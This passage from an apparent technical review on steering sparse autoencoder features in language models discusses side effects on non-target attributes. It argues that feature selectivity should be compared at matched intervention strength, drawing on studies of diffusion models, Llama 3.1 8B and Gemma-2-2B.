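Zhou and colleagues avoid two of these limitations because they chose features by their activations and measured the effects in generated text. They ranked SAE features by pooled *d* for sentiment, topic (sports or business news) and formality. They used diffusion language models, which refine all the words of a text together over many steps instead of writing from left to right. They steered the top 20 features for an attribute and used classifiers to rate the resulting texts.

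On MDLM, a small model of this type, steering at a constant strength shifted non-target attributes by up to 57 percentage points. When the steering was instead concentrated on the steps at which the target attribute normally forms, the largest shift was 33 points. So features that distinguish one attribute well can have large effects on others in the generated text.

Even so, these features were not necessarily selective, because a feature with a high *d* for sentiment may also respond to formality. Zhou and colleagues note that positive sentiment and formality are naturally correlated. They limited themselves to 20 features because lower-ranked sentiment features increasingly affected formality too. This finding is stronger evidence about features chosen by effect size than about features that also passed tests for the other dimensions.

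### Comparing interventions at equal strength

When two features have different side effects, one of them may simply have received a stronger push. Suppose a researcher raises two "female" features to five times their own highest activations, with these invented effects:

| Feature | Effect on gender | Effect on tense |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 |

Which feature seems safer depends on whether the researcher compares them at their original strengths or at equal effects on gender. At the original strengths, B changes tense less. But if the effects are proportional to strength, lowering A's strength until its effect on gender is also 2 reduces its effect on tense to 0.67, which is less than B's.

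Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, examined how much the choice of feature strengths matters. They swapped the strengths of a fixed group of SAE features between sentences with singular and plural subjects, and checked whether the model's preference between "is" and "are" changed. Because different combinations of strengths can rebuild nearly the same activations, they made each swap twice, once with the strengths computed by the SAE's encoder, as a reference, and once with strengths recalculated by an optimisation method.

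They then rescaled the second version to match the first in either the total size of the change to the model's activations or the size of the change in its next-word probabilities (measured by KL divergence).

On 304 new inputs to Llama 3.1 8B, the reference swap changed the model's preference in 175 cases. When the researchers matched the total change in activations, the second version failed to change the preference in 11 of those cases and changed it in one other case. When they matched the change in probabilities, the two versions agreed in all 304 cases. The average difference between their effects was 0.181 logits when matched on activations and 0.021 when matched on probabilities.

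However, matching the probabilities is not always best. In a test of "himself" and "herself" on Gemma-2-2B, the two versions agreed most closely when the researchers matched the change in activations separately at each word. The average difference was 0.012 with this method, 0.047 when matching the probabilities, and 0.085 when matching the total change in activations. The test had only 24 inputs, so this ranking is tentative.

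Matching the next-word probabilities is also partly circular, because those probabilities include the words that the test measures. When Zhang and colleagues left out the two answer words, matching still brought the versions closer together than they were without rescaling in the tests of "is" and "are", but pushed them further apart in the gender test. They therefore use matching to identify differences that remain at equal strength, and do not treat agreement with the reference version as proof that an intervention is faithful to the model.

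The study compares two versions of a change to the same features and does not measure side effects on other dimensions. It still shows that the choice of what to match can change the outcome near a decision threshold. The results of Zhou and colleagues also depend on what is matched. Varying the steering strength over time gave better text than constant steering in 82.2% of comparisons at equal control over the target attribute, but gave more control in only 46.7% of comparisons at equal text quality.

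The adaptive method also intervenes less in total at the same strength setting, because it uses full strength only at some steps. This weaker intervention could account for part of the drop in side effects from 57 to 33 points, unless the effect on the target was the same in both cases.

The most sensible way to compare the selectivity of two features is to match their effects on the target. For example, a researcher could raise each "female" feature until the log-odds of "her" against "his" have risen by 1, then by 2 and by 3, and record the changes in tense, sentiment and certainty each time. Matching the total change in the output would be misleading because that total includes side effects, so a feature with large side effects would receive a weaker push and look less effective than it is. Matching the change in activations could also mislead, because the model may be much more sensitive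 to some directions than to others.
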